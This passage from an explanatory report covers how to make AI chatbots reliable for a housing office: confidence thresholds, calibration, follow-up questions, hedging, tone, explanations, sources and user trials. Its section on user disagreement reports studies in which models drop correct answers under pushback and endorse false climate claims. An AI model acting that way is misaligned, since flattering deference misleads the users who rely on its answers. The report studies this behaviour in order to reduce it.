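Training can make a model respond to the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why earlier attempts to do this failed. In a common training method, the model answers each question several times, and training strengthens the answers that score above the group's average. The method also divides each score by the spread of scores in the group. Most groups contain only one or two kinds of result, such as right and wrong answers. When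 there are two, the division gives a gap of 2 points the same effect as a gap of 10, so the model learns the same thing whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9.

He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, where huge penalties would otherwise have dominated the training. As they raised the target from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their small model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responded to the target, but 81% is well short of 90%. The housing office therefore can't get 90% reliability by asking for it in the instructions. It needs a measure of confidence for each answer and a threshold that it has tested.

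### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model how sure it is, but the figures it gives tend to be too high. In a variant that Moon used, the builder shows the model its own answer in a fresh conversation, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads off the probability that the model assigns to "yes". This requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide. The builder can also use the probabilities of the words in the original answer. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) used these to train small models to decline, and detected no difference between this and training on answers marked right or wrong.

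Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If a model gives three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts, that is a good sign that it can't reliably supply the date. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake. If its training data contained last year's income limit, it may give that figure ten times out of ten. Asking ten times also costs about ten times as much as asking once.

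A separate checker can catch this kind of error if it has its own source of information. The housing office's checker might compare every figure in a reply with the current rules, or recalculate the tenant's eligibility with ordinary software. A second model without access to the rules is less useful, since it may have learned the same outdated limit. No checker can spot a second job that the tenant never mentioned.

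### Testing calibration and setting the threshold

Whatever the method, the confidence figure is of little use until the office has compared it with results. To test calibration, the office grades a sample of answers, sorts them by confidence and counts how many in each band were right. Suppose the chatbot answers 1,000 questions from tenants and the office tests those answers this way. In each row of the table, the last three columns show what would happen if the chatbot answered only the questions in that row and the rows above.

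| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Coverage | Errors among answers given | Value when c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 400 | 392 (98%) | 40% | 2.0% | 320 |
| 95% to 99% | 200 | 188 (94%) | 60% | 3.3% | 400 |
| 90% to 95% | 200 | 150 (75%) | 80% | 8.8% | 100 |
| Below 90% | 200 | 100 (50%) | 100% | 17.0% | −700 |

The model is close to calibrated at the top of the table and badly overconfident below that. When it states a confidence between 90% and 95%, it is right only three times in four. If the office trusted these stated confidences and set the threshold at 90%, the chatbot would score 100 points. A threshold of 95% would raise the score to 400, but 99% would lower it to 320, because the chatbot would then withhold 188 right answers to avoid 12 wrong ones.

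Plotting the error column against the coverage column shows how the error rate changes as the system answers more questions. The office should check the error rate of the newly added answers as well as the total. At 80% coverage, a quarter of the last 200 answers added are wrong. The total error rate is still below 10% because the earlier answers are more accurate, so the system might seem to meet a 90% standard.

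Good calibration is not enough either, because useful confidence scores must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that gave 83% confidence for every question in this sample would be perfectly calibrated, since 830 of the 1,000 answers were right, but the office could not use that figure to decide which questions to decline.

The office should test any threshold on its own tenants' questions, because it may work on one kind of question and fail on another. Moon calibrated a confidence measure on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another. At a threshold of 75%, the measure did worse than giving the models the option to answer "I abstain".

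Coverage, like errors, needs checking for each group of users, because a chatbot that answers 60% of questions overall might answer hardly any from people with irregular wages. The chatbot can also decline only part of a question. It might tell a user the income limit, explain that it can't predict how an officer would average her wages, and give her an adviser's number.

### Asking before answering

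Sometimes confidence is low because the user has left something out, and then the best reply is a question. In the example of 100 questions, suppose the system asks one follow-up about each of the 30 uncertain cases, and the replies raise its confidence to 95% in 20 of them. An answer given at 95% confidence is worth 0.5 points, so the 20 new answers add 10 points. If we subtract 0.1 points per follow-up for the user's effort, the 30 follow-ups take away 3. The total value rises from 35 to 42, and coverage rises from 70% to 90%. A follow-up is worth asking only if a possible reply would change the advice, so the housing office's chatbot should ask about a tenant's income and household size but not her reason for moving.

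Doctors have long asked questions before making a diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new patients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one. Hua and colleagues use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague first complaint and a problem that a clinician could act on. Most medical tests of chatbots start after somebody has closed that gap.

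The researchers wrote four cases that begin with a short, harmless-sounding message and gradually reveal a danger. One is very similar to the case of the woman with the sore calf. It opens with "leg sore maybe pulled it", and the patient later mentions swelling in one calf, a long ride the day before and hormonal contraception. They sent the same messages to three models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They ran each case once with no other instructions and once with a short instruction to ask the most urgent questions before giving advice.

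In 9 of 12 runs without the instruction, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything. With the instruction, none of the 12 first replies did. Without it, all three models treated the sore leg as a strained muscle and suggested remedies such as ibuprofen before asking about the risk of a clot. They already did better when the opening sounded alarming, and all three responded to "chest hurt" with warnings and questions.

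Models that asked questions first did not always ask the right ones. In one case, the patient was vomiting, and the decisive fact was that they had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose. Hua and colleagues repeated this case with a simulated patient who revealed facts only when asked. Before the script disclosed the missed dose, the diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction to ask first and in none of the three with it. All the models recognised the danger once the dose was disclosed, so they had the medical knowledge but had not asked for the fact they needed to apply it.

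This is a small demonstration, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge. They ran each case once per model and condition, graded the replies themselves, and included no cases that turned out to be harmless. The demonstration therefore can't show how often chatbots advise too soon, or whether the instruction would make them alarm people who have nothing wrong with them. Some early advice is also reasonable, such as telling a person who is vomiting to sip water, but the danger is that the person will stop reading there.

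A much larger test suggests that leading models can take a patient's history when that is their assigned job. In *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 31 models questioned simulated patients, ordered examinations and recorded a diagnosis in 333 cases written by clinicians. For each case, the clinicians listed topics that the model had to raise on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol covered 90.8% of these topics on average, and Claude Opus 5 covered 89.9%.

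Claude Opus 5 also got the diagnosis right in 90.7% of cases, but it met every requirement in only 29.4%, the best result of any model. Judging by the scores, that gap comes mostly from missed examinations and other actions rather than poor questioning, since Claude Opus 5 completed all the required examinations and actions in only 44.1% of cases. Missed questions still matter, because a model that covers nine in ten topics on average can leave out the decisive one.

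Fang and colleagues' models were told to examine a patient, whereas Hua and colleagues' models, when not instructed to ask questions, received only a patient's message. A builder should therefore tell the model to ask questions before answering, then check whether it asks about the facts that matter most.

The builder can also have a separate program, instead of the language model, choose which questions to ask. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program, placed between the user and the chatbot. The program uses a map of medical conditions and their symptoms to choose questions that will rule out some of the remaining conditions. The language model only words each question and writes the final reply.

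In 1,034 cases with some symptoms withheld, five models named the exact diagnosis between 57.7% and 71.1% of the time with this program and at most 11.0% without it. The program declined 3.4% of the cases, too few to explain the gain. But the models without it could not ask questions, so the comparison measures how much the missing facts helped, not whether the program asks better questions than a model would. The gain was smaller for the broad type of illness, which may be all a patient needs to know to decide where to go. Models named that correctly about 90% of the time with the program and 75% to 84% without it.

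Extra facts did not always make the advice safer. In a test on whether foods were safe for people with particular conditions, the program cut the number of unsafe foods that Claude Opus 4.8 approved from 42 to 6, out of 186. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number rose from 5 to 26, although overall accuracy improved slightly. An office that adds follow-up questions should check serious errors separately, as it does for the answers themselves.

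### When the user disagrees

A well-chosen threshold is of little use if the chatbot drops its answer as soon as the user objects. UNESCO and University College London tested this for a report on climate information in November 2026. They challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with made-up evidence. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that every model gave way at some point. Some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

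About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement, without any claim of expertise or false evidence. This is a share of the answers that changed, not of all the models' right answers.

In other experiments, models were much firmer on some questions. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) describes a test with 103,939 graded replies, in which models abandoned well-established facts only 1.3% of the time. They conceded more often on logic puzzles, especially when the user's answer took many steps to refute. Most of these concessions came from models that couldn't reliably solve the puzzle in the first place. When the researchers gave two of the models the maximum time to reason, their concession rates on the hardest puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

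The studies used different questions, models and kinds of pressure, so no single rate describes how easily chatbots give way. The puzzle results suggest that a builder can reduce the problem by making the model work through the question again before it replies to an objection. Long arguments also need testing, because every model tested in *SPINE* (2026) gave way more often as the number of turns increased. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 held out best among the commercial models.

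A chatbot that never changed its answer would also be untrustworthy, because users are sometimes right. It should reconsider when the user gives a reason to think the answer is wrong. "I don't think that's right" gives it very little reason to. If the user says "My payslip shows $400 less than that", the ruling may change, so the chatbot should work out the case again. A user's claim to be a housing officer falls between these two, since the chatbot can't check it and officers also make mistakes.

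Even an objection with no reason given is some evidence that an answer is wrong, if users object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Suppose a chatbot assigns its answer a 95% chance of being right, which is odds of 19 to 1. If tenants object to 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, an objection is three times as likely when the answer is wrong. An objection therefore lowers the odds to 19 to 3, or about 86%. That is below a 90% threshold for answering, so the chatbot has reason to check the rules again or refer the tenant to an adviser, but not to switch to the opposite answer, which has at most about a 14% chance of being right.

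Testing whether a model gives in to user pressure requires separating several causes of a changed answer. A model may change its answer just because it is asked twice, and *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that several earlier studies had no comparison in which the question was repeated without pressure. The model may also have been guessing from the start. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counted these cases separately. A Llama model deferred to the user without having known the answer in 41% to 42% of trials, and a GPT model gave up answers it did know in 17% to 19%. The Llama model would benefit from knowing more or declining more often, while the GPT model needs to keep its correct answers when users push back.

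The housing office can run such a test with questions it already has. It would follow each answer with one of four messages: a neutral request to answer again, a plain objection, a false claim about the rules, or a real fact that changes the correct answer. The chatbot should keep its right answers after the first three and revise them after the last. The office should also include some wrong answers, to see whether the chatbot corrects them when a tenant objects with good reason.

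Pressure can also come from people other than the user. Hua and colleagues cite a test of ChatGPT Health in which family or friends played down a patient's symptoms. In borderline cases this shifted the advice, mostly towards less urgent care. If the woman with the sore calf types that her sister thinks it is nothing, the chatbot should still ask about the flight and the swelling, unless the sister has noticed something about the leg.

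## Presenting an answer so that users can judge it

Even a well-chosen threshold for answering lets some wrong answers through, and the user may be the only person in a position to notice them. The designer decides how much help the user gets by choosing whether the reply shows uncertainty, how long it is, how warm it sounds, and whether it comes with reasons, links or a step the user must take first.

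Researchers test these choices by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers and counting how often they follow each. A good design brings people closer to appropriate reliance, which means following the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones. If people follow more of both, the design has made the system more persuasive without helping them judge its answers.

### Saying how sure the system is

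Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to read models' explanations of their answers and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are now old. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, a model's internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The explanations therefore conveyed very little of the information about reliability contained in the models' internal confidence.

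The obvious remedy is to match a reply's wording to the model's confidence. In a further experiment, replies opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. Readers were more confident in the answer when the phrase expressed more confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation from existing data, since no reader received a full set of matched replies.

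Readers' own answers to the questions did not improve, however. When readers overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Doubting an answer does not give readers a better one, so a hedged answer should also tell them where to get help, such as an adviser's phone number.

In a 2023 experiment, researchers asked 404 Americans yes-or-no medical questions and let them use the internet. Most also saw replies from an AI search engine that was right half the time. For some of them, half of the replies began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's unclear, but it seems...").

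| | Gave the AI's answer | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges clearly improved accuracy, while the gain from the general ones could be due to chance. People without the AI were still the most accurate. The hedges helped even though the researchers had placed them at random, regardless of which replies were wrong. They seem to have worked by making people check the replies. People in the first-person group reported using the internet for about 34% of hedged replies and 23% of the others.

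Random hedging is a poor policy for a better system. In the first-person group, a hedge on a wrong reply raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, and a hedge on a right reply lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%. If the system is right with probability p, a hedge changes the user's accuracy by

8.4 × (1 − p) − 3.0 × p

percentage points, which is negative once p exceeds about 74%. These differences are rough, and the sum treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. But it suggests why a disclaimer under every reply is a bad idea for a chatbot that is usually right, and why hedges belong on the answers with low confidence.

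The choice of phrase gives builders only rough control over how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52%, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% and "I am certain it's" 96%. Few builders would guess that "pretty" and "fairly" differ by 16 points. In the medical experiment, people agreed with 73% of the replies that opened with a first-person hedge. This may be so much higher than 4% because those replies went on to give reasons and links, and because a person who refuses to rely on a hedged answer may look the matter up and end up agreeing with it.

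People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it seems more exact. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who use AI. Some took a confidence of 85% to mean the chance that the reply was right. Others thought it was the share of the reply that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One said that high confidence would mean the system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to.

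Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people chatbot replies about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some replies came with labels, percentages or source notes, and others had none. These indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether the reply was right. Some interviewees had expected a low-confidence label to soften the disappointment of a wrong answer, but the experiment showed no sign of a lasting benefit. However, it measured people's impressions of the chatbot, and a label that barely changes those might still prompt someone to check the reply.

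The housing office could avoid some of the ambiguity by saying what the doubt is about. A tenant who reads "I can't tell whether the officer will count your overtime, and if she does you may be over the limit" instead of "I am 70% confident" has a question to ask an adviser.

### Length and tone

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when the reply gave only the answer and a statement of certainty. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They were more confident in the right answer than in the wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none, a difference too small to matter.

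A shorter reply can be less safe if it leaves out a crucial deadline or exception, as many of the chatbots' answers about voting did. The designer should cut what the tenant can neither check nor act on, but keep the conditions.

An answer's tone also affects whether people believe it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list and got a false reply, in either a more or a less conversational style. One reply claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. People found the false information more credible when the style was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the conversational replies seeming less like they came from a machine,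 which people usually assume lacks intuition and feeling.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested how a chatbot's warmth affected people who could check its answers. They gave 199 people six hard factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. The warm version opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a person agreed with it were about twice as high for the warm version as for the neutral one, after adjusting for factors such as the person's trust in chatbots.

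This is weaker evidence against warmth than it sounds. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large, though it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, so warmth may increase agreement whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Warmth also didn't measurably reduce people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could easily pick another wrong one.

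A tenant facing eviction may need some kindness, and nothing here shows that a kind sentence does harm. The danger is that she might believe an answer because it is friendly rather than because the evidence supports it. The office can acknowledge her situation and then state the ruling plainly, without praising her question.

### Reasons for the answer

Giving a system's reasons may not help users judge its answers, though many designers expect users to spot bad reasons. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews or answer law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Working with the AI improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's suggestion whether it was right or wrong.

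Chatbots explain their answers by default, and they do so fluently. In the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no questions using replies from a fictional model called Theta. Four of the replies were right and four were wrong, and each came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

| Reply contained | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
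|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones. This is because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the useful comparison is within each column. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it for wrong ones.

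The researchers had produced the wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. Without sources, people rated how well the explanations justified the answer at 5.51 out of 7 for wrong answers and 5.52 for right ones. A model can argue equally smoothly for either side, so a reader who doesn't know the subject can't use the smoothness to tell whether the answer is right. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was right, 71% wanted to ask one if they saw the answer alone, and 28% did if they also saw an explanation.

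Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the system is right and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that people treat the housing chatbot as they treated Theta, and that 90 of its 100 answers are right. Adding explanations would then lead tenants to follow about 5.9 more right answers and 0.9 more wrong ones. The explanations are worth adding unless following a wrong answer is about seven times as bad as ignoring a right one, or worse.

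By the office's estimates, trusting a wrong "you don't qualify" is 30 times as bad as doubting a correct one. For "you should apply", doubting a correct answer is worse than trusting a wrong one. On these figures, a persuasive explanation does good when the chatbot encourages a tenant to apply and harm when it tells her she doesn't qualify. Tenants may well behave differently with a chatbot that is usually right, so the office would have to test this, but it should not assume that one format suits both messages.

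In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by it. In their experiments, an AI suggested routes through mazes. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the route much quicker than solving the maze. Explanations that took as much work to follow as the task itself did not reduce overreliance.

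It helps when a reply shows figures that the reader can test. The Theta experiment contains an accidental example. One wrong reply stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the population of Brazil as about 213 million and that of South America as about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so other differences between the questions may have contributed.

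For example, the chatbot could tell the tenant, "I counted three people in your household and $3,150 a month before tax. The limit for three is $3,000." She can see at once whether it counted her lodger or used a month with unusual overtime. A paragraph on the subsidy's purpose would make the reply longer without giving her anything to check.

Another idea is to let people ask questions about the explanation. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people a deliberately flawed model for forecasting bicycle hire, with charts showing how weather and time of day affected its forecasts. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) One group could ask a chatbot about the charts, and the other had a fixed list of questions and answers. Both groups made more accurate forecasts than the model, with an average error of 99 bicycles compared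 with the model's 121, but there was no detectable difference between the two groups.

The trial is small and preliminary. All participants had the charts and practised on cases where they saw the true figures, so the trial can't show that the explanations caused the improvement. Most people also know that few cyclists go out in a gale, which gave participants a way to catch the model's errors. Participants made only modest use of the help. A builder who has a good page of fixed answers has no reason yet to replace it with a chatbot.

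### Links that nobody opens

Theta's links were real and relevant, and the pages were mostly accurate. Links from chatbots in actual use are less dependable. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six models instructed to cite their sources included a link in 85% to 98% of their replies about the news. A builder also needs to know whether the linked page supports the claim, which these percentages don't measure.

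Estimates of citation accuracy vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found a range of 40% to 68% for three AI search engines. Deep research agents, which search at length and write a report, reached 79.1% at best. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark with a range of 78% to 94%. The tasks and graders differed, so the higher figures don't show that citations improved. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that their links usually worked and led to pages on the right topic. Factual support was the weakest point for every provider, and it got worse when the models searched more.

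A reader who opens a cited link and finds no support for a claim can't conclude that the claim is false. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), the support is sometimes on another page cited elsewhere in the reply, or on a page that the chatbot found but never cited. Some claims have no support in anything the chatbot found.

Few readers open the sources cited in an AI summary. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page carried an AI summary, people clicked on one of the summary's sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. The questions that trigger summaries may need less reading, though the difference remained after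 the researchers allowed for the length and form of the query. Some people also have little need to check, such as someone who only wants the year a film came out.

People open sources far more often when researchers have set them a task, but still only a minority of the time:

| Study | What people were doing | How often they opened a source |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Their own Google searches | About 1% of visits with an AI summary |
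| Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* | 12 students judging the accuracy of replies from nine chatbots | About 12% for ChatGPT, the highest of the nine |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Answering hard questions with Theta | About 26% of replies with sources |

Some people check sources whenever they can and others never do, which averages don't show. In the Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source and 45 did so every time they could. Yazan and colleagues saw the same pattern with a browser extension that logged the pages people visited. Of their 199 participants, 82 looked at ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots were much less likely to look, and whether the answer was wrong made no detectable difference. Those who did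 look seldom followed the chatbot's own links, which made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened.

People who open a source often still accept a wrong answer. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of that gap may reflect other differences between the two groups. Yazan and colleagues found no link between visiting ordinary websites and accuracy. They had built their questions around errors that are common in search results, so a search often led back to the same error.

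The housing office should therefore assume that most tenants will read only the reply. It can quote the sentence of the rule that decides the case, give the rule's date, and link to the exact paragraph for the few who want it. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which people engaged more with evidence that opened inside the page than with links that led away from it. Ordinary software can also check that the quoted words appear in the current rules.

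### Making people think first

Designers can make people check an AI's answer when they wouldn't do so unprompted. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to do this with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. One group had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to wait for it, and another saw it only on request. These steps reduced overreliance compared with showing only the suggestion and an explanation, but did not end it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The steps also gave less help to people who don't enjoy hard thinking, who may be the users who need it most.

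A later test with professionals suggests that deciding first makes people more stubborn as well as more careful. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional finding before they saw the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. There is a hint of the same effect in ChatBench, where people who had tried a question by themselves gained less from having the stronger model.

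Liao and Sundar's experiment included a lighter kind of friction. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking whether evidence backed the reply, which some could ignore and others had to press before going on. The rest had neither. According to McVerry, the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed the button. Nearly half of those who could ignore the button pressed it.

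Two things limit what a builder can learn from this experiment. First, people who choose to press a button may already be doubters, although that can't explain an effect among those who had to press it. Second, every reply was false, so any loss of trust counted as a success, and a button that made people doubt everything would have done just as well. The housing office should test the button on correct answers too before adopting it.

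Any added friction also has to involve something the user can supply. A radiologist can form a view of a scan before she sees the software's. A tenant asked "Do you think you qualify?" can only guess, and she may then hold to her guess. It makes more sense to ask her to confirm the income and household size on which the ruling depends, and only before the message that could cost her $3,600. If every reply needs a confirmation, she will soon press the button without reading.

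### Descriptions and marks on images

The blind man with the box of tablets can't compare a description with the picture, so he relies on its wording more than a sighted user would. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017). They sat with six blind or visually impaired participants, who read posts whose captions were sometimes wrong. When a caption did not fit the post, participants tended to trust the caption and invent details to reconcile the two.

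In an online experiment with 100 more people, the researchers varied how the captions expressed confidence. People were more inclined to conclude that a mismatched caption was wrong when the wording stressed the chance of error, and more inclined to think they were missing some detail when it stressed the chance of being correct. "There is a one in five chance that this is wrong" is therefore better than "I am 80% sure" for helping people recognize a wrong caption, although both contain the same information.

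The posts gave these people some context to compare with the caption. Often there is no such context, and then the blind man knows from a warning that he should be careful, but not what to be careful about. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people about how they check AI output. The interviewees took a second picture, used touch or asked a sighted person, and they also compared one app with another.

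Software can compare descriptions for the user. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, collected several descriptions of the same image and showed users where they differed. Their 15 blind and low-vision participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as they did with a single description, and 14 of them preferred seeing the variations. For the man with the tablets, "three readings gave 50 milligrams and two gave 500" is far more useful than a general caution. However, all the readings may share a mistake, for instance when glare hides a digit.

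A radiologist can see the image herself, and software usually explains its advice by marking a region of it. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists, chest X-rays with advice the doctors believed came from an AI. The advice came with a marked region in some cases and with similar images from earlier patients in others.

| | Doctors right when the advice was right | Doctors right when the advice was wrong |
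|---|---|---|
| Marked region | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar images | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The marks helped doctors when the advice was right but didn't protect them when it was wrong. They show where the software found something, so the doctor doesn't have to search for it, but a shadow that isn't a tumour looks just as convincing inside a box. The study didn't test advice without an explanation, so the figures don't show how much either format adds.

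Marks on scans have failed to help radiologists before. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) compared mammograms that American radiologists had read with and without an older generation of marking software, in more than 320,000 women. The radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and raised about as many false alarms either way. Current software is much more accurate, which should make its marks more helpful. Evaluators still need to count what radiologists miss outside the marked regions, because a mark draws attention to one place and away from others.

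The evidence for these choices is uneven, and much of it comes from people who had no stake in the questions they answered. A builder should test each row of this table with the system's own users and watch for the sign in the last column.

| Choice | Benefit | Cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge the answers with low confidence | People check more and follow fewer wrong answers | They drop some right answers and may like the system less | People follow hedged and unhedged answers equally often, or ignore every hedged one |
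| Keep the reply short | Length no longer lends false confidence | An exception or deadline may go missing | Users ring the helpline about something the reply left out |
| Use a plain tone | False answers lose some of their appeal | Distressed users may find it cold | Users leave before they reach the ruling |
| Give reasons | People follow more right answers | They also follow more wrong ones | Agreement with deliberately wrong test answers rises |
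| Show the facts and rule behind the ruling | Users can correct what the system got wrong about them | The reply takes longer to read | Users never correct a fact, even when testers plant a wrong one |
| Link to sources | Those who open them catch more errors | The mere presence of links adds credibility | Hardly anyone opens them, or the pages don't support the claims |
| Ask for the user's judgement first | Overreliance falls | People dislike it and may cling to a first guess | People reject more right answers, or enter anything to get past the step |
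| Show where several descriptions of an image differ | Blind users can spot doubtful details | It takes longer to listen to | The descriptions agree on details that are wrong |
| Mark a region on a scan | Doctors confirm real findings more often | False marks persuade too | Doctors miss more outside the marks than they did without them |

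## Running a trial with users and measuring their reliance

Most of the evidence on hedges, reasons and links comes from people answering questions that researchers set. To find out how its own chatbot affects tenants' decisions, the housing office has to give it to some tenants, withhold it from others and compare what they decide. The trial should also record whether tenants follow the advice, because a poor result can mean that they ignored good answers or that they believed bad ones, and the two problems need different remedies.

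### Setting up the trial

One published trial comes close to what the office needs. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food assistance. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the eligibility rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers set the suggestions in advance so that each caseworker saw between 53% and 100% correct ones. The control group got 49% of the questions right, and those with suggestions got 70%.

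The office should recruit the people who will use the chatbot, including tenants with irregular wages, Spanish speakers and people who have never applied. Researchers often recruit whoever is easiest to find. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or paid online workers, and many did tasks unrelated to anything they knew. Choosing participants this way can hide benefits as well as harms. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that newer staff gained the most, so a trial with only experienced caseworkers would have made the chatbot look less useful.

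The office should assign the chatbot to tenants at random. If tenants choose for themselves, those who pick it may be more comfortable with forms and would have decided better anyway. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to record. To preserve this, the office has to count everyone it assigned, including people who gave up halfway, since the chatbot may have served them worst. Gosciak and colleagues found that only 63% of the caseworkers in their study passed an attention check, but they kept the others in their main results because caseworkers are often distracted at work too.

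The control group should use whatever tenants use now, such as the web page, the helpline or a neighbour. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, the chatbots' apparent benefit disappeared in this comparison. The caseworkers had instructions not to use Google or other tools, so their gain of 21 percentage points is relative to working from memory. It would probably be smaller for caseworkers with a policy manual open. The office also needs to score the chatbot alone on full write-ups of the same cases. Otherwise, it can't tell whether tenants failed to use good advice or never received any.

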